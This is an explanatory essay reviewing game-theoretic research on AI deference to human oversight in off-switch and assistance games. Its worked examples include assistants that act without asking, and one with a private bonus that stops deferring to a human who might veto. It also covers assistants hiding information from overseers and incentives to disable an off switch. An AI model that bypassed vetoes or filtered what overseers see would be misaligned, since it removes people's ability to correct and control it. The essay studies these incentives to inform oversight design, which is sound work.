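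### How hard it is to find the best pair

In the File Deletion Game, the human has only four policies, since she can approve or veto for each of two versions. For each policy, the rule on expected vetoes gives the assistant's best reply, so finding the optimal pair by hand takes a few minutes. But each additional possible observation doubles the number of her policies, so with 30 she has more than a billion.

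Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof constructs a game from a network of points, some of them linked. The human and the assistant each see one point, possibly the same one. The action is good if a link connects their two points, worth nothing if no link does, and disastrous if both have seen the same point. To avoid disaster, they have to divide the points into two groups. The assistant defers only when its point is in one group, and the human approves only when hers is in the other. The expected payoff then equals the number of links between the groups. Finding the best policies therefore means dividing the points so that as many links as possible run between the groups, which is a well-known NP-hard problem called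 MAX-CUT.

*On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, an earlier paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, is also about two distant agents who cannot communicate. Checking whether they can reach compatible decisions is easy if each has two options, but NP-complete, and so just as intractable, if one of them has three or more. The network game is hard even though the assistant needs only two of its moves, deferring and switching off, because the parties are looking for the best policies, not just compatible ones.

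Garber and colleagues study a human who ignores the signal partly because the best policy pair for her is easy to compute. Her policy does not depend on the assistant's, so finding it takes one average for each of her possible observations. The assistant then compares acting, switching off and deferring for each of its own observations. With 30 observations on each side, this takes 60 short calculations. The procedure as printed does not compare acting with switching off, so when both are better than deferring, the assistant acts even if switching off is best. Comparing all three values corrects this.

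This quick method finds the optimal pair in the File Deletion Game but not in the game with two numbers, where it yields a payoff of 1/2 instead of 3/4. In a large game, a designer cannot easily calculate the shortfall, because that requires knowing the best possible payoff, which is NP-hard to compute.

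## The version-number game: a better-informed human is deferred to less

An assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer to one whose knowledge it already has. Garber and colleagues show that between these extremes, giving the human better information can make the best assistant ask less often rather than more, and so can giving the assistant worse information.

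### Three versions of the operating system

Their example is a variant of the File Deletion Game. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system. The code is either type A, which works on 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works on 1.1 and 2.0. All six combinations are equally likely, and the assistant sees the type of code but not the version. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

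| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 2, she approves, because both types work. If it is 1, she cannot tell 1.0 from 1.1, and the four possible payoffs average −0.75, so she vetoes. Knowing the type of code would not change her mind, since the average over the two versions is −0.5 for type A and −1 for type B. With either type, deferring is therefore worth 1 to the assistant, a one-in-three chance of +3. Acting alone is worth only 0.67 with type A and 0.33 with type B. The best assistant always defers, the code runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. (The appendix to the full version of the paper prints 2/3, but the payoffs above give 1, as does the main text.)

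Now suppose she sees the full version number. If she goes by the version alone, she vetoes on 1.0, where the code is worth −2 on average, and approves on 1.1, where it is worth +0.5, and on 2.0. The assistant's options are then worth:

| | Acting alone | Deferring | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | +0.67 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Type B | +0.33 | +2.00 | 0 |

The assistant should run type A code without asking and defer only when the code is type B. The code then runs in every state except the one worth −5, and the expected payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. No other pair of policies does as well. She should always approve on 2.0, which leaves her four policies, and with the assistant's best reply to each they earn:

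| | She vetoes on 1.1 | She approves on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| She vetoes on 1.0 | 1.00 | **1.33** |
| She approves on 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Learning one more digit has raised the payoff by a third and halved the number of requests. The assistant still asks about type B code, no longer asks about type A, and asks about nothing new. This is what Garber and colleagues mean by deferring strictly less often.

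### Why it stops asking about type A

An assistant should bypass the human when her vetoes would lose value on average. When she saw only the first digit, she would have vetoed type A code on both 1.0, where it is worth +1, and 1.1, where it is worth −2. Those vetoes saved 0.5 on average. With the full number, she approves type A code on 1.1 and vetoes it only on 1.0, where it works, so asking her about type A can now only block a good action.

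She has a good reason to approve on version 1.1, because type B code gains 3 there and type A code loses only 2. But all of the benefit comes from type B. When the code is type A, she no longer stops the one run that fails, because she is following her better-founded rule.

If the assistant kept asking about everything after she learned the full number, the pair would earn 7/6, which is 1/6 more than before because of her new approvals on 1.1. They would earn another 1/6 if the assistant instead ran type A code on 1.0 without asking, since she would have vetoed it. The new information therefore favors a different division of labor without making constant asking any worse.

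The assistant needs to know what the human can see. Suppose it believes she sees the full version number, but she actually sees only the first digit. It runs all type A code without asking, and she vetoes type B code on both 1.0 and 1.1. The pair then earns 5/6, less than the 1 they would have earned if the assistant had always asked.

Over the full range of what she might know, the number of requests rises, falls and rises again, while the payoff only rises:

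| What the human sees | What the assistant asks about | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing (asking would gain nothing) | 0.50 |
| First digit of the version | Both types | 1.00 |
| Full version | Type B only | 1.33 |
| Full version and type of code | Both types | 1.67 |

The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well oversight is working. If a company gave its overseers a better dashboard and requests then dropped by half, it could not tell from the drop alone whether anything had gone wrong.

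### An assistant that sees less

Garber and colleagues also give an example in which the assistant's information changes and the human's stays the same. A programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and her code is equally likely to contain few, some or many bugs. The assistant can try to fix all the bugs, but it sometimes introduces new ones. The attempt is worth:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
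|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

The human knows her own skill but not the number of bugs. A novice approves because the attempt is worth +3 to her on average, and an expert vetoes because it is worth −1.

Suppose the assistant can tell all three levels apart. An expert's veto prevents a loss if there are few or some bugs, but blocks a gain of 2 if there are many. The assistant therefore asks when there are few or some bugs and acts alone when there are many. Every worthwhile attempt goes ahead and no harmful one does, so the expected payoff is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6.

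Now suppose the assistant sees less and can tell only whether there are more than a few bugs. If there are, an expert's veto is equally likely to prevent a loss of 1 or to block a gain of 2, so the veto is harmful on average. The assistant then acts alone, and asks only when there are few bugs. Requests fall from two thirds of cases to one third. The payoff falls to 5/3 because the assistant now also goes ahead when an expert has some bugs.

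Restricting what the assistant can see does not always make it rely more on the human. In this game, a partial restriction would halve the number of requests and lower the payoff. But an assistant that could not see the bugs at all would have nothing to contribute, so it would always ask, and the pair would earn 3/2.

### Why the payoff cannot fall

In both examples, more information raised the payoff or would have done so. More generally, free information cannot hurt a single rational decision-maker, and a theorem that Garber and colleagues take from Lehrer and colleagues extends this result to two cooperating players.

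In the theorem, one arrangement of observations is more informative than another if the players, each working separately, could recreate the poorer observations by adding noise to the richer ones. Covering up the second digit of a version number counts as adding noise. The players may coordinate the noise with a shared coin toss, as long as the toss is independent of the facts of the case. According to the theorem, a more informative arrangement never lowers the payoff of the optimal policy pair, whatever the payoffs and the probabilities of the states. Conversely, an arrangement that does at least as well as another in every such game must be more informative.

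The pair cannot do worse, because a player can always ignore information. A human who sees "1.1" can act as though she had seen only the 1, and the assistant can keep asking about everything, so the old payoff of 1 is still available. This argument allows the assistant's policy to change, but guarantees that the pair will not switch to a worse one.

The condition that each player blurs their own observation separately is essential. In the game with two numbers, where the action is good only if the numbers differ, the best policies earn 3/4. If somebody instead compares the numbers, tells the human only whether they match, and tells the assistant nothing, the pair earns 1, because the human approves exactly when the numbers differ. Information has been lost overall, since neither player now knows either number, but the human has learned something that depends on what only the assistant could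 see. Two players blurring their own observations separately could not produce this result, so the definition does not count the new arrangement as less informative.

The theorem also assumes that both players adopt the best policies for their new situation. The assistant that earned 5/6 did not adopt its best policy, because it misjudged what the human could see.

### Signaling is not the cause

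Nayebi attributes the drop in deference to signaling, with the assistant waiting less because waiting itself conveys information. The version-number game seems to fit this account. When the human sees the full number, she can infer from a request that the code is type B, but she would learn nothing from an assistant that asked about everything. Garber and colleagues suggest that the most useful thing to communicate can change as she learns more, and that the assistant may then wait in fewer states.

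However, they test this explanation by replacing her with a human who ignores the signal, and the reversal remains. In the version-number game, that human vetoes whenever she sees a first digit of 1. If she sees the full number, she vetoes on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0. A human who understood the requests would make the same decisions, so the assistant's best replies and the payoffs of 1 and 4/3 don't change. Learning that the code is type B raises its expected value on 1.1 from +0.5 to +3 and lowers it on 1.0 from −2 to −5, but neither change reverses her decision. The same is true of the bug-fixing example, because the novice always approves and the expert always vetoes. Signaling therefore doesn't cause the reversal in either example, though it might in some other game.

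Garber and colleagues' own explanation is based on the sets of states in which the two players can make the code run. Two types of code and three versions give six states, and so 64 possible sets. The players can't achieve all of them, because the assistant can only make each type of code run always, never, or exactly when the human approves, and the human has to use the same approval rule for both types. If she sees only the first digit of the version number, they can achieve 14 sets. If she sees the full number, they can achieve 34, including the original 14.

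The best of the new sets contains every state except the one worth −5. To achieve it, type A code has to run on all three versions. She vetoes it on 1.0, so the assistant must run it without asking. In the bug-fixing example, the best set becomes available only when the assistant can distinguish some bugs from many, and achieving it requires an extra request. Information can only add sets, so the payoff cannot fall. There is no general reason to expect the best new set to require more requests or fewer, because that depends on the payoffs.

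These results show that such reversals can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they would arise in real systems. In the version-number example, the best policy pair is unique both before and after the human sees the second digit, so small changes to the payoffs would not remove the reversal.

### When informing the human lowers the payoff

The theorem assumes that the human learns what she can from a request. If she ignores the signal, better information can leave her worse off. In Garber and colleagues' example, she is in one of three situations, the assistant sees either A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely:

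| | Assistant sees A | Assistant sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Situation 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she knows which situation she is in, she approves only in situation 1, because the action is worth −0.5 on average in situation 2. The assistant can do no better than always defer, and they earn (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

If she can tell only whether she is in situation 3, she vetoes there and approves otherwise, because the payoff in the other two situations averages +0.25. The assistant now defers when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B. They earn (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

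Knowing less makes her more lenient, and the assistant can correct for leniency by withholding the bad proposals. Strictness is harder to correct. The assistant could gain the +2 in situation 2 despite her veto only by acting alone whenever it saw A, which would also lose 4 in situation 3.

A human who knew that the assistant asked only after seeing A would not have this problem. She would approve in situation 2 even with full information, and the pair would earn 1/2 whether or not she had it. The pair does worse when she has better information about her own situation but fails to interpret the request. Giving the assistant more information never hurts if the human ignores the signal, because her behavior doesn't depend on the assistant's policy and the assistant in effect faces an ordinary decision problem on its own.

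Garber and colleagues point out that if an assistant serving such a human could choose what she observes, it might have a reason to choose the less informative view. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of incentive in a much broader family of games, in which the parties can move several times and influence what the other sees. The paper defines interference as taking an action that leaves the human with less information than another action with otherwise the same effects. It identifies three reasons why even an assistant whose goals match the human's exactly might interfere.

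One reason for an assistant to hide information from a human is to pass on what it knows. A human wants to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips, and looks at a list of available versions. The assistant knows which are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that any version she picks will work, even if she doesn't know that it has hidden any.

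Like a request for approval, the shortened list is informative because of the policy behind it. The human learns more from it than from the full list if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, but less if she knows only that entries are missing. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not reduce what she can learn, even if some of its individual actions would. The assistant has no need to hide anything for this reason if it has no private information or can send her messages freely. They still expect the problem to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

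Another reason is that the human makes mistakes. In one example, she has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. From a long manual she would learn which is right and by how much, and from a short summary only which is right. If she errs more when she thinks less is at stake, she can do better with the summary. With one plausible error rate, she earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she gets careless when she learns from the manual that the difference is only 1. This can happen even if neither party has any private information.

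The assistant may also want to learn her preferences. If she is choosing between two machines that differ only in ways she hardly cares about, the assistant learns little from her choice. By making one of them look like a different kind of machine, it can find out which kind she prefers and use that later. This is the most troubling of the examples, because she chooses based on a false description. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers.

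Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two attributes. She saw one attribute of every product. The assistant saw the other attribute of some products and could hide products from her. When it saw none of these attributes, hiding anything lowered the payoff. The more it saw, the more products it was worth hiding, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what she knew about it. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which in effect made the decision for her.

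They conclude that such interference is not always bad and suggest that systems could tell users when it happens and let them override it. An overseer seems to need at least that, because a person who sees a filtered view cannot tell from the view itself whether the assistant filtered it to help her or for some other reason. The human who ignores the signal could also be taught what a request means, which would not require hiding anything from her.

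### Whether less deference is a problem

Garber and colleagues give two reasons to worry when the assistant asks less, even if the human ends up better off. First, it is useful to know when an assistant has a reason to avoid being stopped, whether or not stopping it would be good. Second, the payoff may leave out part of what the human values, as it might in the File Deletion Game. Many ways of writing down goals cannot express more complex preferences.

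*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) had already examined a similar conflict, in which the human gives orders instead of the robot asking for approval. In the paper's model, a human who sometimes makes mistakes gives a robot an order at each step. The robot uses her orders so far to estimate what she wants, then decides whether to obey. If its model of her is right, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more about her goals, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

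If the robot's model omits something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model instead includes extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeys more and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues warn that the advantage of autonomy can easily turn into a loss, so they recommend erring on the side of obedience while models remain imperfect.

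Their human gives bad orders because she makes mistakes, whereas the human in the version-number game reasons perfectly and merely lacks the assistant's information. But an omission does the same kind of damage in both cases. Suppose that one time in twenty she has a reason not to run any code just then, perhaps because a colleague is using the files, and that the payoffs leave this out. If the assistant asks, she vetoes. If it runs type A code without asking, she suffers an additional loss L:

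- acting alone on type A is worth 0.67 − 0.05 × L;
- asking about type A is worth 0.95 × 0.33, or about 0.32.

Asking is better once L is greater than 7. That is slightly more than any loss in the original table, and deleting files that a colleague needs could easily be that bad. The argument from omitted values therefore shows that a gain of 1/6 in the model is weak evidence for taking away her veto, particularly over actions she could not undo. But the payoffs also leave out the time she spends answering, which favors asking less, so the argument does not show that an assistant should always ask.

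An assistant's reasons for deferring can also change without anyone changing its goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference in the original off-switch game as "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration". It draws on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own observation that an assistant able to get the human's information from another source might prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the version-number game, an assistant that could see the version number could run exactly the code that works without consulting the human. In both games, a routine change to a dashboard or to file permissions could alter which actions the human has a chance to stop.

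An assistant built to Nayebi's design, which puts deference above everything else, avoids this and waits even if the human often makes mistakes. Without added communication, its deference lowers the payoff by 1/6 in the version-number game, from 4/3 to 7/6, and by 1/3 in the bug-fixing game, from 11/6 to 3/2.

Nayebi also proves that an assistant can be fully open to correction and still do harm on average, or escape correction and still do good on average. In the version-number game, for instance, an assistant that always defers to a human who approves only on version 1.0 gets an average payoff of (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67, while one that always acts alone gets +0.50. To guarantee that an always-deferring assistant does no harm on average, Nayebi has to assume that doing nothing is not harmful on average and that the human is vigilant, meaning that she vetoes whenever her evidence, including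 the request and any message, makes stopping the better choice. The expected payoff is then at least 0, though it may be well below the best the pair could achieve.

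## Adding a message channel before the decision

The best assistant in the File Deletion Game runs legacy code without asking, because the human cannot tell legacy from modern code and would veto some code that works. If the assistant could tell her which kind it has, she would judge both kinds correctly and it could ask about both. Garber and colleagues added a round of messages to the game. They found that an assistant able to report everything it sees can always defer, but that limited communication can make it defer less than it would with no communication.

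After both parties have made their observations and before the assistant moves, each sends the other one message from a fixed list. They send at the same time, so neither can reply. The messages are cheap talk. The assistant's message can depend only on what it has observed, but its move can also depend on the human's message.

A message's meaning comes entirely from the sender's policy. If only one message is available, it conveys nothing, so this is equivalent to having no messages. Making more messages available never lowers the payoff of the optimal policy pair, because the parties can leave the extra ones unused.

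### When one party can report everything

If the assistant has at least as many labels as possible observations, it can report its observation exactly, so the human knows everything that either of them knows. There is then an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always defers. If the human can report everything she sees, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never defers. Both results follow from the earlier theorem on redundant observations, because a party that has shared everything it knows has no more information to add to the decision.

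In the File Deletion Game, two labels are enough for a full report in either direction:

| Who reports | Who decides | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Assistant for legacy code, human for modern code | 1.75 |
| Assistant reports the type of code | Human, every time | 2.00 |
| Human reports the version | Assistant, every time | 2.00 |

The payoffs give no reason to prefer one direction of reporting to the other, but the human can veto the assistant's actions only if the assistant reports to the human. A designer who suspects that the payoffs leave something out should therefore have the assistant report. One who mainly wants to save the human's time might have the human report instead.

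A full report also undoes the reversal in the version-number game. If the assistant can add "type A" or "type B" to a request, it again does best to ask about both.

The theorem shows that a fully reporting assistant can always defer without loss, but not that it must. In the bug-fixing game, an assistant that can tell only whether there are more than a few bugs could report this to the programmer. If there are more than a few, both the novice and the expert would approve, so asking and acting alone have the same result.

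The assistant also doesn't need a separate label for everything it can observe. Two observations can share a label if they would lead the human to approve in exactly the same situations. For example, an assistant that recognizes a hundred kinds of code needs only two labels if each kind works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 but not both.

### One label too few

As communication increases from no messages to a full report, the number of requests can fall and then rise again. In Garber and colleagues' example, the assistant sees A1, A2 or A3, and the human independently sees B1, B2, B3 or B4 with equal probability. A1 and A2 are rare (say 5% each), and A3 is common (90%).

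The stakes are much higher in the rare cases, where the action can gain or lose 200, than in the common one, where it gains at most about 11. To make the sums easier, each entry below is the payoff multiplied by the probability of what the assistant sees:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | +1 |
| B4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The expected payoff is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four because the human's four situations are equally likely.

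Without messages, the human learns nothing from a request if the assistant always asks, so she adds up each row. Only B4 has a positive total, so she approves only there, and their payoff is 30/4. The best alternative is for the assistant to ask about A1 and A2 and act alone on A3. She still approves requests only in B4, which contributes 20, and A3 contributes −1 − 1 + 1 + 10 = 9. The payoff is then 29/4, so always asking is better.

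With two messages, the assistant can attach one label to A1 and the other to A2. The human approves A1 in B1 and B4, for a total of 15, and A2 in B2 and B4, for another 15. If the assistant acts alone on A3, that adds 9, so they earn 39/4. The assistant now asks in only 10% of cases.

With a third message that labels A3, the human approves A3 in B3 and B4, which contributes 11 instead of 9. The payoff rises to 41/4, and the assistant again asks every time.

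The proof's step for two messages mistakenly leaves out policies in which two observations share a label, so it does not show that the assistant should go from always asking, to rarely asking, to always asking again. The assistant could use one label for A1 and the other for both A2 and A3. On seeing the shared label, the human adds the A2 and A3 columns, gets −11, +4, −9 and +20, and approves in B2 and B4. That contributes 24, and with the 15 from A1 the assistant and the human again earn 39/4. Always asking is therefore as good as acting alone on A3.

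A small change repairs the example. If the entry for B3 and A3 is 1.5 instead of 1, the payoffs become:

| Messages available | Always asks | Asks about A1 and A2, acts alone on A3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | **30/4** | 29.5/4 |
| Two | 39/4 | **39.5/4** |
| Three | **41.5/4** | 39.5/4 |

The better policy in each row now does strictly better than every other policy. Any entry strictly between 1 and 2 would work, because the policies tie with two messages at 1 and with no messages at 2. This repair is not from Garber and colleagues, whose full paper uses an entry of 1. The version in the AAAI proceedings states the result but omits the example, and refers readers to the full paper for the proof.

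With the repair, their conclusion holds however rare A1 and A2 are, because the entries in the table already include the probabilities. If A1 and A2 together made up one case in a thousand, adding a second label would take the assistant from asking in every case to asking in one in a thousand. Garber and colleagues add that such games exist for any starting number of messages, although their worked example covers only the step from one message to two.

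### Why the second label reduces requests

The stakes in A1 and A2 are so high that they determine the human's answer to any request that might concern either one. The assistant has to decide whether that answer would also be right for A3.

Without messages, she vetoes everything except in B4. Her vetoes of A3 prevent a loss of 1 in both B1 and B2 and block a gain of 1.5 in B3. They help on balance, so the assistant should ask. With two labels, a request for A3 has to share a label with A1 or A2. If it shares one with A2, she approves it in B2, because approving is the right response to A2 there. Her vetoes of A3 then prevent only the loss of 1 in B1 and still block the gain of 1.5 in B3. They now do harm on balance, so the assistant does better to act without asking.

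In the version-number game, too, the human adopted a rule that was better overall but less suited to one kind of action. Here, the assistant's own explanations make her better at judging the rare actions, but the common one no longer fits any of the categories she has learned to judge.

With two labels, acting alone on A3 raises the payoff by only 1/8, or about 1.3%, and removes her veto over 90% of actions. If the payoffs omit even a modest reason for stopping some of those actions, a designer should require the assistant to keep asking. Adding the third label is better still, because asking is then the best policy even without that requirement.

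### Labels that the human misreads or ignores

The labels get their meaning from the assistant's policy, so the human has to know that policy. If she mixes up the two labels, she approves A1 in B2 and B4, where the entries are −10 and +10, and makes the matching mistake with A2. Requests then contribute nothing on average, and the pair earns only the 9.5/4 from A3, compared with 30/4 without labels. Ordinary words reduce this danger because, as Farrell and Rabin argued, people who share a language start from the usual meaning. Numeric risk codes or colors that a designer chose arbitrarily lack this protection.

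If the human ignores the signal, including any labels, she approves only in B4, no matter how many labels the assistant has. An assistant that knows this always asks, and the payoff stays at 30/4. The drop in requests therefore depends on her understanding the messages, unlike the reversal in the version-number game. Garber and colleagues write that all their counterintuitive results hold even when the human ignores the signal. They prove this for the results about what each party observes, but it cannot be true of the results about the assistant's messages, because messages she ignores have no effect.

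If the assistant wrongly assumes that she reads the labels, it acts alone on A3 while she judges every request by the old rule. They earn 29.5/4, only slightly less than with no labels, but she can no longer stop most actions.

### Messages from the human to the assistant

It seems natural that an assistant should ask less as the human tells it more. When the human knows the action's value and the assistant is merely unsure of it, a precise result supports this intuition. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, mainly study whether assistants that defer individually still do so in a group, but they first calculate when a single assistant should ask. Its belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The human approves an action worth u with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes.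 Asking is then at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If β is 1 and the variance is 8, the assistant should ask whenever its estimate lies between −4 and +4. Suppose the human's messages halve the variance and leave the estimate at +3. The range shrinks to between −2 and +2, so the assistant now takes an action without asking her that it would have asked about before.

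When both parties have private information, the human's messages can have the opposite effect. In another example from Garber and colleagues, she sees a number from 1 to 4 and the assistant sees one of five letters. All 20 combinations are equally likely, and the assistant cannot send messages:

| | X | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | +10 | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| Human sees 2 | −30 | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
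| Human sees 3 | +10 | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| Human sees 4 | −30 | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

If she cannot send messages either, they should aim for the two payoffs of +10. The assistant asks when it sees X and switches itself off otherwise, and she approves if she sees 1 or 3. They earn 20/20 = 1 on average. If the assistant also asked when it saw B, they would gain 1 if she saw 1 but lose 30 if she saw 3, because she could not tell a B request from an X request.

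Suppose she can send one bit saying whether her number is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). If she says "lower", the assistant can safely ask about B, since she will approve it on 1 and veto it on 2. If she says "upper", it can likewise ask about D. It can also run A without asking after "lower" and C after "upper", because each is then worth +1 whichever of the two numbers she has. Every good action goes ahead and no bad one does, which raises the payoff to 26/20 = 1.3.

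Taking the bit away halves the share of cases in which the assistant asks, from 40% to 20%. It doesn't make the assistant more inclined to bypass her, though:

| | Human can send one bit | Human cannot send messages |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks | 40% | 20% |
| Assistant acts alone | 20% | 0% |
| Assistant switches itself off | 40% | 80% |

Without her message, the assistant never acts without asking her. It asks less often because it drops more actions, which makes it less useful to her but doesn't reduce her control.

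If she could report her exact number, the assistant would know which actions were good and would never need to ask. So when she sends the message, requests rise from 20% to 40% with one bit and could fall to zero with two.

### How much room an explanation needs

An approval form might require an assistant to select a reason for its request, with "deletes records" and "changes permissions" as the only options. A routine action fits neither. If the assistant selects one of them anyway, the human will judge the action as that kind, so the assistant may do better to carry it out without asking. A "routine" option would correspond to the third label.

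The usefulness of a free-text field depends on how many kinds of request the human can tell apart, even though the assistant can write anything in it. If she skims a long explanation and sorts it into "deletion" or "permissions", the assistant effectively has only two labels to choose from.

Reading and answering requests also take time. In the repaired example with three labels, always asking raises the expected payoff by 0.5 compared with asking only about A1 and A2, but it adds a request in the 90% of cases that involve A3. If the time spent on each request lowers the payoff by more than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, the assistant should go back to acting alone on A3. This threshold is only about 5% of the expected payoff, so a full explanation restores deference here only if requests take little time to handle.

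The timing of the penalty for communicating also matters. Benavoli and colleagues let the human describe her preferences before the assistant chooses, and penalize her message in proportion to its length. That penalty has already been incurred when the assistant chooses, and is the same whether it acts, defers or does nothing, so only the further message needed to answer a request counts against deferring. They conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalize communication. In practice, a long briefing at the start of a task need not discourage an assistant from asking later, but a tedious approval screen could.

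## An assistant with interests of its own

Garber and colleagues assumed that the assistant and the human receive the same payoff, and all their results depend on it. Real assistants may have other incentives. A company may earn a fee for each task its assistant completes, or training may reward finished work more than caution. The human then has to consider whether a request for approval, or the lack of one, reflects the assistant's interests instead of hers. Economists first worked out how conflicting interests affect advice in the case where the expert can only talk and the other party always decides.

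### What a biased expert can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an expert who knows something a decision-maker needs to know but who wants a somewhat different decision. The expert can send any message without penalty, and the decision-maker then chooses. In equilibrium, where each one's policy is a best response to the other's, the expert in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and shows that the theorem was correct.

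For example, suppose an assistant knows what share of a computing budget a job needs, and every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human chooses what share to give the job, and her loss is the square of the difference between that share and the share the job needs. The assistant always wants the job to get a little more than it needs. The extra amount, b, is the assistant's bias, and the human knows its size.

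The overseer can't rely on exact reports from an assistant with interests of its own. If she believed them, an assistant with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.4 for a job that needs 0.3. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report to correct for this, the assistant would add 0.2 instead.

A vaguer report can be believable. Suppose the assistant says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the need is below or above some cut t. She answers "low" with the middle of the lower interval, t/2, and "high" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + t)/2. At the cut itself, the assistant must be indifferent between the two words, so the share it wants there, t + b, has to lie halfway between her two answers. A lecturer at MIT, in a 2025 class published by MIT OpenCourseWare, solves this for the cut:

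t = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and she gives 0.15 if the assistant says "low" and 0.65 otherwise. If the job needs exactly 0.3, the assistant prefers 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. If the job needs 0.25, the assistant prefers 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "low".

The same condition applies at every cut if there are more than two intervals, and it makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length x, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b. This sum must equal 1 and x must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

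2N(N − 1)b < 1

For two intervals, the bias must be below 0.25, and for three, below about 0.083. The table shows how much of her expected loss remains after the most informative report, compared with having no report at all:

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Share of her loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 100% |

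The intervals are unequal because the assistant is tempted to exaggerate the need. With a bias of 0.1, "low" means the need is in the bottom 30% of the range, while "high" means only that it is in the top 70%. The assistant's reports are therefore more precise when they go against its own interest.

A babbling equilibrium, in which the decision-maker ignores every message, exists however large the expert's bias is. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further conditions, both parties would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they could choose before the expert learned the facts.

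An unreliable channel can even help. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) let a random message replace the expert's once in 126 times on average. With a bias of 0.1, three intervals become possible, with cuts at 0.04 and 0.32, and the decision-maker's expected loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. The expert uses almost all the available messages to mean "lowest", so a random message nearly always looks like "lowest" too. The decision-maker therefore answers "lowest" with 0.1, although the middle of that interval is only 0.02. This answer is closer to what an expert who wants more than the job needs would like, so the expert is more willing to admit that the need is tiny.

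She could also stop asking for advice and let the assistant choose the share. It would always give the job b too much, so her loss would be b². With a bias of 0.1, she loses 0.01, about a third of the 0.031 she loses when she relies on its advice. Letting it choose is better for her than deciding without information at any bias below about 0.29, so even an assistant too biased to give useful advice may decide better than she would alone. But this result assumes that she knows nothing about the job that the assistant doesn't, and in the File Deletion Game she has information that the assistant lacks.

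### A private bonus for running the code

For an expert who can only talk, the choice of words matters only through its effect on the other party's decision. But an assistant that could act alone gives up the decision when it defers, and the human may then veto an action the assistant wants. The following variant of the File Deletion Game, which does not come from Garber and colleagues, shows how this changes what a request reveals.

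Suppose the assistant receives the human's payoff plus a private bonus k whenever the code runs, whether or not she approved it. Her own payoffs stay the same. Under the policies that were optimal without a bonus, she vetoes on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The assistant's options are then worth this much to it:

| | Acts alone | Defers |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | 1 + k | −0.5 + k/2 |
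| Modern code | k | 2.5 + k/2 |

The assistant still runs legacy code without asking. For modern code, deferring is better when 2.5 + k/2 is greater than k, that is, when the bonus k is below 5. In that range, the assistant behaves exactly as it did when it shared her interests. When it asks, she can still be certain that the code is modern, and she still earns 7/4.

Once the bonus exceeds 5, the assistant never defers to a human who might veto. All the code runs, including modern code on version 1.0, and the human's payoff falls to (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1/2. She can't recover the loss by responding differently to requests, because the assistant would ask only if it knew she would approve.

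The limit of 5 is the size of the loss that her veto prevents. In general, a bonus changes the earlier comparison between deferring and acting alone to

value of deferring − value of acting alone = −P(veto) × (E[v | veto] + k)

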